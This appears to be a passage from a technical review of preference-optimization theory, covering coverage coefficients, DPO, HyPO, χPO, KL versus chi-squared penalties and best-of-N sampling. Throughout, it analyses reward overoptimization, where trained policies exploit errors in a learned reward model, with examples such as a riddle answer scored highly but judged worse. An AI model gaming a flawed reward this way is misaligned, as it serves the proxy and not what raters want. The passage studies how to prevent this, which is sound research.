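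These smaller coefficients assume that the features capture what raters care about. If the features leave something out, the data may look well covered while the reward model is wrong about the target's answers. Exact pessimism over a whole class of neural networks also takes too much computation. Zhu and colleagues suggested that a penalty for leaving the reference policy, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, could serve as a substitute. The 2.8-nat example shows why others later doubted that a KL penalty was strong enough, and why Huang and colleagues turned to a chi-squared penalty, which grows with C itself.

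### Offline and online methods

DPO and reinforcement learning start from the same penalized objective but enforce the penalty differently. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference changes how much coverage each method needs. They call DPO offline because it evaluates only responses in the dataset, and reinforcement learning online because the policy generates new responses during training. The reward model is still trained on the fixed dataset, and nobody labels the new responses.

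Their counterexample has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. If a DPO policy's implied reward for each of the first two is too low by 0.01, and β is 0.1, the policy gives each of them about 90.5% of the probability that the best policy would. The remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third response. The margin between the first two is still correct, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO was meant to optimize.

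The result is less dramatic than the infinity suggests. The policy loses at most 9.5% of the range of the true reward, and real language models give every response at least a tiny probability. The mechanism matters more than the number. DPO's training loss constrains a policy only on responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to other responses without affecting the loss. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall in the penalized objective is at most a constant times the product of the maximum ratio over all policies and the root-mean-square error of its implied reward on the data. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible without a finite maximum ratio.

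An online method measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. If the learned reward lies between −R and R, the trained policy satisfies K ≤ 2R/β, because beyond that the KL penalty would exceed the largest possible gain in reward. Only policies within that bound need good coverage, so the guarantee uses the maximum ratio among them, which is never larger than the maximum over all policies.

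With R at 5 and β at 0.1, the limit on K is 100 nats. Even with a limit of 1 nat, a policy can give a response 10% of the time when the reference policy gives it tens of thousands of times less often. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty therefore can't achieve a guarantee based on coverage of the target alone.

They turned the analysis into a method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples to the DPO loss. It needs no reward model or extra labels. They trained models from the open Pythia family of language models for one pass over TL;DR and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

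| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Over five passes, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did. The results are averages over three random seeds, and the gap in win rate at 1.4 billion parameters is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. On chat, with only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. DPO lowered the starting model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the score with HyPO was 8.09. HyPO still did worse on TL;DR than published results for full reinforcement learning, so the way the penalty is computed probably explains only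 part of the gap between DPO and full reinforcement learning.

Moving outside the dataset can sometimes help a policy. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which raises the total probability of other responses. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when the responses share features and the data cover those features well, because the policy can then move to a good response that the dataset lacks. Without shared features, DPO may raise the probability of bad responses instead.

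### Loss shape and coverage together

Coverage determines how far an error in the fitted margins can grow, while the shape of the loss limits its initial size. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) combines both effects in a single bound for DPO, IPO and related methods.

Suppose training ends with an average loss that exceeds the minimum by a small amount s. If the loss curves sharply around its minimum, margins must be close to their ideal values for the excess to be that small. If it is nearly flat, they can be far off. With c for the curvature, the average squared error of the margins on the data is at most of order s/c. Coverage then carries the error over to the ideal policy's responses, which multiplies it by C. For small s, the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one is therefore at most of order

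√(C · s / c)

The effects of a flat loss and poor coverage multiply, because only the ratio of the coverage coefficient C to the curvature c matters. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin m grows. Its curvature is σ(m)σ(−m), which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.0007 at m ≈ 7.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR and measured the difference in log-ratios between the two responses and the curvature of the loss. By the end of training with the logistic loss, the difference had reached 73 nats (a margin of 7.3 with β at 0.1) and the curvature was 0.00066. With the squared loss, the difference was under 5 nats and the curvature was 2. A 3,000-fold drop in curvature weakens the bound as much as a 3,000-fold increase in C. Summary quality, as judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, followed the same pattern.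 It rose at a similar speed under both losses, but under the logistic loss it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it held steady.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss made little difference on a summarization task. The conflict may be partly due to the range of β, since Agarwal and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1, whereas the logistic loss needed a β of about 10 in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of results also agree on early training. A developer who stops at the peak gives up little by using the logistic loss, but has less room for error in deciding when to stop.

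The bound uses coverage of the ideal policy only, although Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs more. The theorems differ in their assumptions, as Agarwal and colleagues assume that all log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, which excludes responses that the reference policy never gives. They also measure the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one, which gives little weight to misplaced probability, so the 9.5% leak in the three-response example comes to only 0.1 nats.

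### Where coverage bounds stop being useful

A pessimistic method depends most on the coefficient of the best policy, and that policy is unknown. The penalty above can choose among a few options without this coefficient, but methods that work on language models may need it. The best strength for Huang and colleagues' penalty depends on C, and they know of no way to find it from the data. A default setting gives a guarantee proportional to C/√n instead of √(C/n), which is about 16 times weaker when C is 250.

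C is also hard to estimate for a policy the developer already has. The ratio for any one response is easy to compute from the two models' probabilities, but a few rare responses can dominate the average. For the policy that moved 1% of its probability to a one-in-a-billion response, a sample of 50 responses misses that response 60% of the time. The developer would then estimate C at about 1, when it is 100,000.

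For long texts, the coefficient is usually extremely large. C is at least e^K, so the 1.4-billion-parameter DPO policy in Song and colleagues' experiment, at 45 nats, had a C of more than 10¹⁹. A guarantee that multiplies the reward error by the square root of that number is useless, yet the policy wrote usable summaries. Its reward estimates must have generalized from the dataset's responses to new ones. Feature-based coefficients are meant to describe this generalization, but nobody knows which features to use for a large neural network.

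Checking coverage piece by piece isn't enough. Suppose every response consists of an opening and an ending, and the dataset contains only opening A with ending C and opening B with ending D. Each piece appears in half of the responses, but raters judge whole responses. If they prefer the first combination, their labels can't show whether A or C made it better, so the data don't show how good a response that combines A with D would be. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of separate steps can leave a loss that no amount of data removes, even if the true reward is just a sum over steps. Coverage of whole responses is sufficient, but its coefficient can grow exponentially with length. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens in an answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

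Even perfect coverage, with a C of 1, does nothing about biases that raters share.

The bounds describe the worst case, in which the reward model's errors fall on the responses that the policy favours. This would be unlikely for a policy chosen without reference to the learned reward. Optimizing against that reward makes it much more likely, because training raises the probability of responses whose rewards are overestimated.

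## Holding the policy back: KL and chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty grows with C, so it discourages a policy from moving to responses that the data barely cover. Huang and colleagues combine it with the usual KL penalty, and their method in effect maximizes

(average learned reward) − β · [(C − 1)/2 + K]

In the two-response example from the previous section, the reward model overrated the new policy by about 1. With β at 0.1, the KL term is 0.28, too small to offset that error, while the chi-squared term is about 12.5. For the best-of-42 policy, which has the same KL divergence, the chi-squared term is 1.0.

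### Three sources of error

Let s be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on the data, and let C be the coverage coefficient of some target policy. By the same argument as for a greedy learner, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the target's by at most the amount by which the penalized objective underestimates the target's true reward, plus the amount by which it overestimates the trained policy's.

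The first amount is at most about √C · s + βC, where √C · s comes from the change-of-measure step and βC from the penalty. The second is at most about

√C_t · s − βC_t/2

where C_t is the trained policy's own coefficient. Nobody knows C_t in advance, but the penalty grows in proportion to C_t while the possible error grows only with its square root. The expression therefore never exceeds s²/(2β), whatever C_t turns out to be. Up to constant factors, this gives

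loss in true reward ≤ √C · s + βC + s²/β

The first term is estimation error, which no choice of β removes. The second is bias, which arises when a large β keeps the policy from making even the improvements that the data support. The third is overoptimization error, which grows as β shrinks because a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

Only the last two terms depend on β. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

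β = s/√C

and all three terms then equal √C · s. If s is 0.02 and C is 4, the best β is 0.01 and each term is 0.04. With β ten times larger, the bias rises to 0.4 and the overoptimization error falls to 0.004. With β ten times smaller, the two figures swap. Since s shrinks like 1/√n, a developer with four times as many comparisons should halve β.

A KL penalty can't replace the chi-squared term in this argument because K can grow as slowly as the logarithm of C_t. The possible error can then outgrow the penalty, and the bound on the second amount fails.

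### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), changes one line of DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO computes its margin from log z, and χPO computes it from z + log z:

m = β [ (z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l) ]

The loss is still −log σ(m), though χPO also clips the margin to at most twice the range of the true reward.

The new formula comes from the same algebra as DPO's. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r(y) = β log z plus a constant for the prompt. Under the mixed penalty, it satisfies r(y) = β(z + log z) plus a constant. In both cases, the constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted. The method still needs the logarithm because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can't be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on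 the KL term prevents this.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a policy trained this way maximizes the penalized objective under its own implied reward. The three-term argument therefore applies to χPO, even though χPO trains no separate reward model.

Solving the two equations for z shows how the penalties differ. Under KL, z is an exponential function of r/β. Under the mixed penalty, z is much larger than log z once it is well above 1, so z grows roughly in proportion to r/β. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest possible ratios are of order

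exp(R/β) for DPO and 1 + R/β for χPO

With R at 1 and β at 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11. With β at 0.01, they are about 10⁴³ and 101. The linear limit applies only to increases in probability. χPO can still cut a response's probability by a factor of exp(R/β), because log z dominates for small z.

The limit is strict for long answers because z is the ratio for the whole response. At a β of 0.05, the limit is a ratio of about 21, or 3 nats. The log-probability of a 200-token response can therefore increase by an average of only 0.015 per token.

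### A wrong reward function with ten comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. For a dataset of n comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 1/(2n) of the time, and a poor response the rest of the time. With n = 10, each rare response has a probability of 5% and the poor response 40%. The learner is told that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

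Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, so the chance that neither rare response appears is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner picks the wrong one and β is 0.1.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
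| Poor | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

DPO's policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(learned reward/0.1). The safe response gets 0.5 × e⁵ = 74.2, the bad one 0.05 × e¹⁰ = 1,101, and the other two 0.05 and 0.4. Dividing by the total of 1,176 gives the probabilities in the table. The policy's true reward is

0.063 × 0.5 + 0.00004 × 1 ≈ 0.03

For χPO, each ratio solves z + log z = (learned reward/0.1) − c, where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here c is about 3.18. The safe response has a right-hand side of 1.82, which gives z = 1.45 and a probability of 0.5 × 1.45 = 72%. The bad response has 6.82, which gives z = 5.17 and a probability of 26%. The other two have −3.18 and a z of 0.04. The true reward is

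0.723 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 1 ≈ 0.36

The reference policy's expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30, so χPO improves on it despite the wrong reward function, while DPO loses almost all of that reward. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the dataset, the safe one from 50% to 6% and the poor one from 40% to almost zero.

χPO's advantage here is insurance against a wrong guess. If the learner had picked the correct reward function, DPO would have earned 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. Averaged over a fair coin toss between the two functions, DPO earns 0.50 and χPO 0.49. Caution pays off on average when overestimates are more common among the top-scoring responses than real finds, which is likely if a policy can choose among a huge number of barely tested answers.

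A larger β would also have helped DPO. With β at 0.55, DPO earns about 0.34 with the wrong reward function. Huang and colleagues rule out this fix by adding a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest (by 0.15 when n is 10). If β is below 1/(2 log n), or 0.22 here, DPO overoptimizes on the first prompt, and if β is above that value, it chooses the safe response on the second prompt at most two thirds of the time. At best, DPO's loss shrinks like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it requires only four times as many.

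### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Other researchers had tried to make DPO more conservative by adding a supervised loss that encourages high probability on the reference policy's responses. This method has a guarantee based on coverage of the target policy alone, but the proof requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning that if the model can represent two reward functions, it can also represent every weighted average of them.

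The same two-prompt problem shows that the method can fail without convexity. The two reward functions are mirror images, and the reference policy gives both rare responses equally often. So when neither rare response appears in the data, the two resulting policies have the same DPO loss and the same supervised loss. Adding the supervised term at any weight therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the method fails just as DPO does.

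If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, both rare responses would have a learned reward of 0.5, the same as the safe one. With β at 0.1, the resulting policy on the first prompt would give the safe response 83% of the time and each rare one 8%. The average would fit the comparisons equally well and have a lower supervised loss, and its policy would earn about 0.50. The counterexample therefore depends on the model being unable to represent this average. Neural networks don't satisfy convexity in general, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but a large network may well be able to represent such an average. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that the supervised loss is useless in practice.

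### What the χPO guarantee assumes

With β tuned to the target policy, χPO's loss in true reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

68 · V · e^(2R) · √(C log(N/δ)/n)

where N is the number of policies the model could represent and V is the largest margin that any of them implies. The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty.

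The way the bound scales is more useful than its numerical value. With rewards between 0 and 1, V = 2, C = 4, a thousand candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound falls below 1, the most any policy could lose, only when n exceeds about 40 million. The factor e^(2R), which is 22,000 at R = 5, arises because strong preferences are hard to measure precisely.

The assumption that the reference policy generated the responses often fails. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a pool of models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. A developer training a smaller model on that dataset can't compute the probabilities those models gave their answers. The ratio in the chi-squared penalty then measures distance from the developer's own reference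 policy, which may differ greatly from the distribution that produced the data.

Their alternative, PEPO, makes the policy cautious where models disagree. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small DPO-style add-on to the model on each, which produces an ensemble. Once the members' probabilities are adjusted to a common scale, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it. If three members gave a response 30%, 20% and 1%, only the 1% would count. To sample a response, PEPO draws one from a single member and is less likely to accept it when the other members give it a lower probability. Generation is therefore slower on prompts where the members disagree.

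For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO that depends only on coverage of the target policy and doesn't require knowing how the data was generated. PEPO also improved on DPO in their tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. These models are much larger than the one in the χPO experiment below, but the proof doesn't extend to them.

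Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) analyses versions of χPO for labels that someone has flipped at random with a known probability ε, for instance to protect raters' privacy. These flips multiply the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of comparisons needed rises by the same factor as in the two-cluster model.

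If an adversary controls a share α of the labels, Weng and colleagues' bound gains a term proportional to α that more data can't reduce. This improves on *SquareχPO* (2025), where the corresponding term was proportional to √α. With 1% of labels corrupted, the factor falls from √α = 0.1 to α = 0.01. A chi-squared penalty can't remove this term, because it limits how far errors spread to new responses but doesn't correct errors in the labels themselves.

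### Preferences that no reward can describe

Without the Bradley–Terry model, preferences can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving no single best response. A common goal is then the minimax winner, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that covering such a policy is no longer enough. In their construction, the data cover a minimax winner well, with a maximum ratio of at most 2, but every algorithm can fall short by a fixed amount however many comparisons it has.

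A dataset can cover the minimax winner perfectly without revealing which response it is. For example, suppose the dataset compares only A and B, which tie. In one world, a third response C always beats B but loses to A 70% of the time, so A is the minimax winner. In another world, A and B swap roles, so B is the winner. Both worlds produce the same dataset. In the first world, a learner that picks B loses to C every time, and one that splits evenly between A and B loses to C 65% of the time.

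Under the Bradley–Terry model this can't happen, since a tie between A and B means they have equal rewards and so do equally well against C. The result matters for datasets that mix raters with different tastes, because their combined preferences generally don't follow a Bradley–Terry model.

Huang and colleagues' iterative version of χPO is a partial remedy. It first fits a model of which response wins each comparison, then repeatedly improves the policy, rewarding each response according to its predicted success against the current policy. The result is close to a minimax winner if, for any policy, the data cover some response that is nearly the best reply to it. In the example, the best reply to B is C, which the data lack.

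### The summarization experiment

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset for 512 prompts. DPO and χPO used the same learning rate, batch size and optimizer. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

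| β | Passes | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

DPO and χPO did about equally well at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data. DPO got much worse with more passes or a smaller β, while χPO's performance dropped far less. During a two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, whereas χPO kept improving until it levelled off in the second pass. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence.

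The experiment supports the claim that χPO tolerates bad settings, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO. The best win rates, 56.5% and 55.8%, are within the margin of error of each other. Comparing the methods at the same β also favours χPO, because its penalty at any given β is stronger. Huang and colleagues report no results for DPO with a β above 0.05, so the table doesn't show whether stronger regularization would have prevented DPO's decline.

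Most of the χPO runs didn't use the algorithm in the theorem either. The ratio z made training unstable, so the researchers also tried replacing it with its fourth root, z^(1/4), and varied the weight on the KL term. They picked the best of four combinations for each of several settings, and only the run with two passes at a β of 0.05 used z itself. At that β, the fourth root raises the limit on a response's ratio from about 21 to 21⁴, or from 3 nats to 12. Huang and colleagues say this weaker penalty has a similar guarantee, with a somewhat slower rate. Picking the best of four combinations could account for a difference of a percentage point or two, but not for the gap between 0.5% and 51.6%.

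Even so, this result comes from one small model on one task, and χPO also fell below 50% after four passes at a β of 0.05. Other methods have since used the chi-squared penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), for example, uses the same mixture of KL and chi-squared terms to get guarantees based on coverage of the target policy alone.

### The case for KL

More recent theory is more favorable to the KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure success by the KL-regularized objective itself, which is the average true reward minus βK. A learner needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βg), instead of the usual 1/g², to come within g of the best possible value. With β at 0.1 and g at 0.001, 1/(βg) is 10,000 and 1/g² is a million.

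The saving comes from the curvature of the regularized objective. By the algebra behind DPO, a policy falls short of the optimal value by exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy. Small errors in the learned reward move the policy only slightly from the optimum, and the objective is nearly flat there, so the shortfall grows with the square of the error.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the first has a true reward 0.01 higher than the second but a learned reward 0.01 lower. A greedy learner picks the second response and loses 0.01. With β = 0.1, the best regularized policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time and the trained policy gives it 47.5% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.0005. If both gaps are halved, the greedy learner's loss falls by half, to 0.005, but the regularized shortfall falls to a quarter. Since reward errors shrink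 like 1/√n and the regularized shortfall scales with their square, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n.

Unlike plain DPO, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each estimated reward before applying the KL formula. Without this step, the shortfall depends on the squared errors under policies between the learned one and the best one, so the data would have to cover all of them. If the subtraction makes every error an underestimate, the policies in between give the responses with the largest errors less probability than the best policy does, so the data only has to cover the best policy.

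*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier preference-data result that doesn't use the uncertainty margin. It has the same 1/n rate, but multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The fast rate also disappears when β is small. For S prompts with A possible responses each, Ji and colleagues write the problem in terms of what amounts to a single quantity,

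M = S · A · C / n

where C is the maximum ratio for the best regularized policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest shortfall that any algorithm can guarantee is M/β if β is above √M, and √M if it is below. With M at 0.0001, the shortfall is about 0.001 at a β of 0.1 and 0.01 at a β of 0.01, and it stays at about 0.01 for any smaller β. A version of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm achieves this. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, find the same pattern for forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's.

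### Why both results hold

Huang and colleagues ask how much less true reward the trained policy earns than any target policy that the data cover. The fast rates instead describe how close the policy comes to the best value of reward minus βK. A policy can reach that best value and still earn less true reward than the target, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

A short calculation connects the two. If a policy's shortfall on the regularized objective is M/β, and the target's KL divergence from the reference is K, then the true reward it gives up is at most

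M/β + βK

A large β keeps the first term small, but the second doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so a developer who wants to match the target has to lower β as n grows. The sum is smallest at β = √(M/K), where it equals 2√(MK), which shrinks like 1/√n instead of at the fast rate. Lowering β can also increase M, since the best regularized policy moves further from the data and its C can reach e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

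The four-response example doesn't contradict the KL theorems either. With β = 0.1, the best regularized policy puts 94% of its probability on the good rare response, so C is about 19. With one prompt, four responses and ten comparisons, M is about 7.5, so the theorems give no guarantee here.

Chi-squared still has an advantage when each penalty is judged by its own objective. Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall on a chi-squared-regularized objective shrinks like 1/n without any coverage condition or uncertainty margin, because the penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference. In their simulations, and in a test on images of handwritten digits, poor coverage increased the shortfall under KL but made little difference under chi-squared once there was a moderate amount of data. However, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty may earn less true reward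 than the best one under KL.

The choice of measure depends on why a developer wants the penalty. Staying near the reference policy may be valuable in itself, for example because it preserves skills that the comparisons don't test. In that case, the regularized objective is a sensible goal, and the fast rate does reduce the amount of data needed. If the penalty is only there to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward, true reward is the better measure, and the KL penalty loses its advantage.

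## How far to optimize for a given amount of data

A developer has to decide how far the policy may move from the reference, whichever penalty they use. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as that distance grows. A formula that also includes the number of comparisons did not appear until 2026.

### Best-of-N sampling as a measure of pressure

Many of these experiments apply optimization pressure through best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses and needs no training. If no response occurs twice, the KL divergence is

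K = log N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, let a response's rank u be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher. Picking the best of N multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N · u^(N−1). Averaged over the picked responses, the logarithm of this factor is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the result is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for an N of 1,000 and 8.0 for an N of 8,192.

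Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on K. If the reference policy gives only two responses, each half the time, K never exceeds 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when even the most likely response has a probability far below 1/N². For N = 8,192, that is far below one in 67 million, which is realistic for long answers but not for short ones.

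Best-of-N also shows where the square root of K comes from. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of N samples lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and log N is close to K. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a multiple of √K limits the gain of any policy, provided that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. An exact formula appeared two years later. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the best policy under a KL penalty gains

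β · (K + reverse K)

where the reverse K averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses. For normal rewards this comes to exactly √(2K) standard deviations. For other distributions it can be quite different. A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability can't rise by more than 0.5, whatever K is.

### The rise and fall of true reward

These formulas assume that the policy optimizes the true reward. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when it optimizes a learned one. Writing d for √K, they found that true reward followed

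d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N

d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. They had settled on the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Under the best-of-N formula, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Since the KL divergence K is the square of d, a policy has lost its entire gain when K reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak value.

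One of their examples shows the decline on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". At N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high. The 6-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judges scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. This larger model was also imperfect, since it scored an answer about potholes, the winner at N = 30,000, at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

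Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Random error in the learned reward doesn't explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the learned one and keeps rising with it.

The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so its size predicted the height of the peak. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline after it, but a and b followed no clean pattern as the number of comparisons grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

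All the labels in that study were correct by the large model's standard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using open models, values of N up to 12,500 and, in half of the runs, 25% of the labels flipped. Single reward models led to overoptimization with and without the flips. The researchers then trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and gave each response the lowest of its five scores. With this method, best-of-N no longer overoptimized, and the final true reward was about 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. Part of this improvement comes from avoiding the decline at large N, but the results still show that a dataset can support more optimization than the curve for one reward model suggests.

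*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win rate and assumes that the reward model ranks most pairs of the reference policy's responses correctly. Under these conditions, no other way of selecting among samples has a better guarantee than best-of-N with the right N, but best-of-N still exploits the reward model's errors if N is too large.

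A developer choosing N can't assume that true reward has a single peak as N grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point, but this is too strong. Suppose that only responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned reward, and those in the top 0.1%, are good. Best-of-N then picks a good response 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and almost always at N = 10,000. There is a single peak if average true quality rises with the learned reward up to some point and then falls, which fits the averages that Gao and colleagues measured.

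### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw the rise and fall with IPO and SLiC as well as DPO, in runs at seven values of β. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in K, but the best-of-N formula, a parabola in √K, fitted them about as well. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all.

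Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the loss constrains a policy outside the dataset, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample. If the data contain one label for y₁ over y₂ and one for the reverse, a policy that always gives some third response fits the data as well as one that splits evenly between y₁ and y₂. More comparisons would constrain the policy more, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did not fit a law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons.

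### A limit from distance and a limit from data

Aouad and colleagues derive such a law from a simple model of selection. There is a very large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. Let the average be 0 and the standard deviation 1. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. Someone chooses n pairs to compare, without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy also knows nothing about rewards, so it earns 0 on average. The trained policy sees all the labels and picks a suitable response, with an average KL divergence of at most K from the reference. Its average gain then satisfies

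gain ≤ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pn)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K follows from the algebra behind DPO. For any policy and any positive number β,

average reward ≤ βK + β log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice is a standard normal variable, for which the average of exp(r/β) is exp(1/(2β²)). Averaging over the random rewards therefore gives

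gain ≤ βK + 1/(2β)

This holds for every β, so we can use the one that makes the right side smallest, β = 1/√(2K). Both terms then equal √(K/2), and their sum is √(2K). At 8 nats, no policy can gain more than 4 standard deviations.

For the limit from data, note that n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses. The labels reveal nothing about the others, which therefore earn 0 on average. So the policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response among those compared, or an unknown one if all of these are below average. Call the resulting reward Z_max. For any positive t, the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

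exp(t · Z_max) ≤ 1 + (sum of exp(t · r) over the suitable compared responses)

On average there are at most 2pn such responses, and each contributes exp(t²/2). The right side therefore averages at most (1 + 2pn) · exp(t²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, exp(t · average of Z_max) is no larger than the average of exp(t · Z_max). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + t/2

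and the best choice of t turns this into √(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

In the second argument, the policy in effect knows the exact reward of every compared response, which is far more than a label reveals, so the flip rate doesn't appear in the bound. The argument relies much more heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. If reward were a weighted sum of a few known features, comparisons would also reveal the rewards of responses that nobody compared, and with enough comparisons only K would limit the gain. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the law describes real reward models.

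### How close a policy can come

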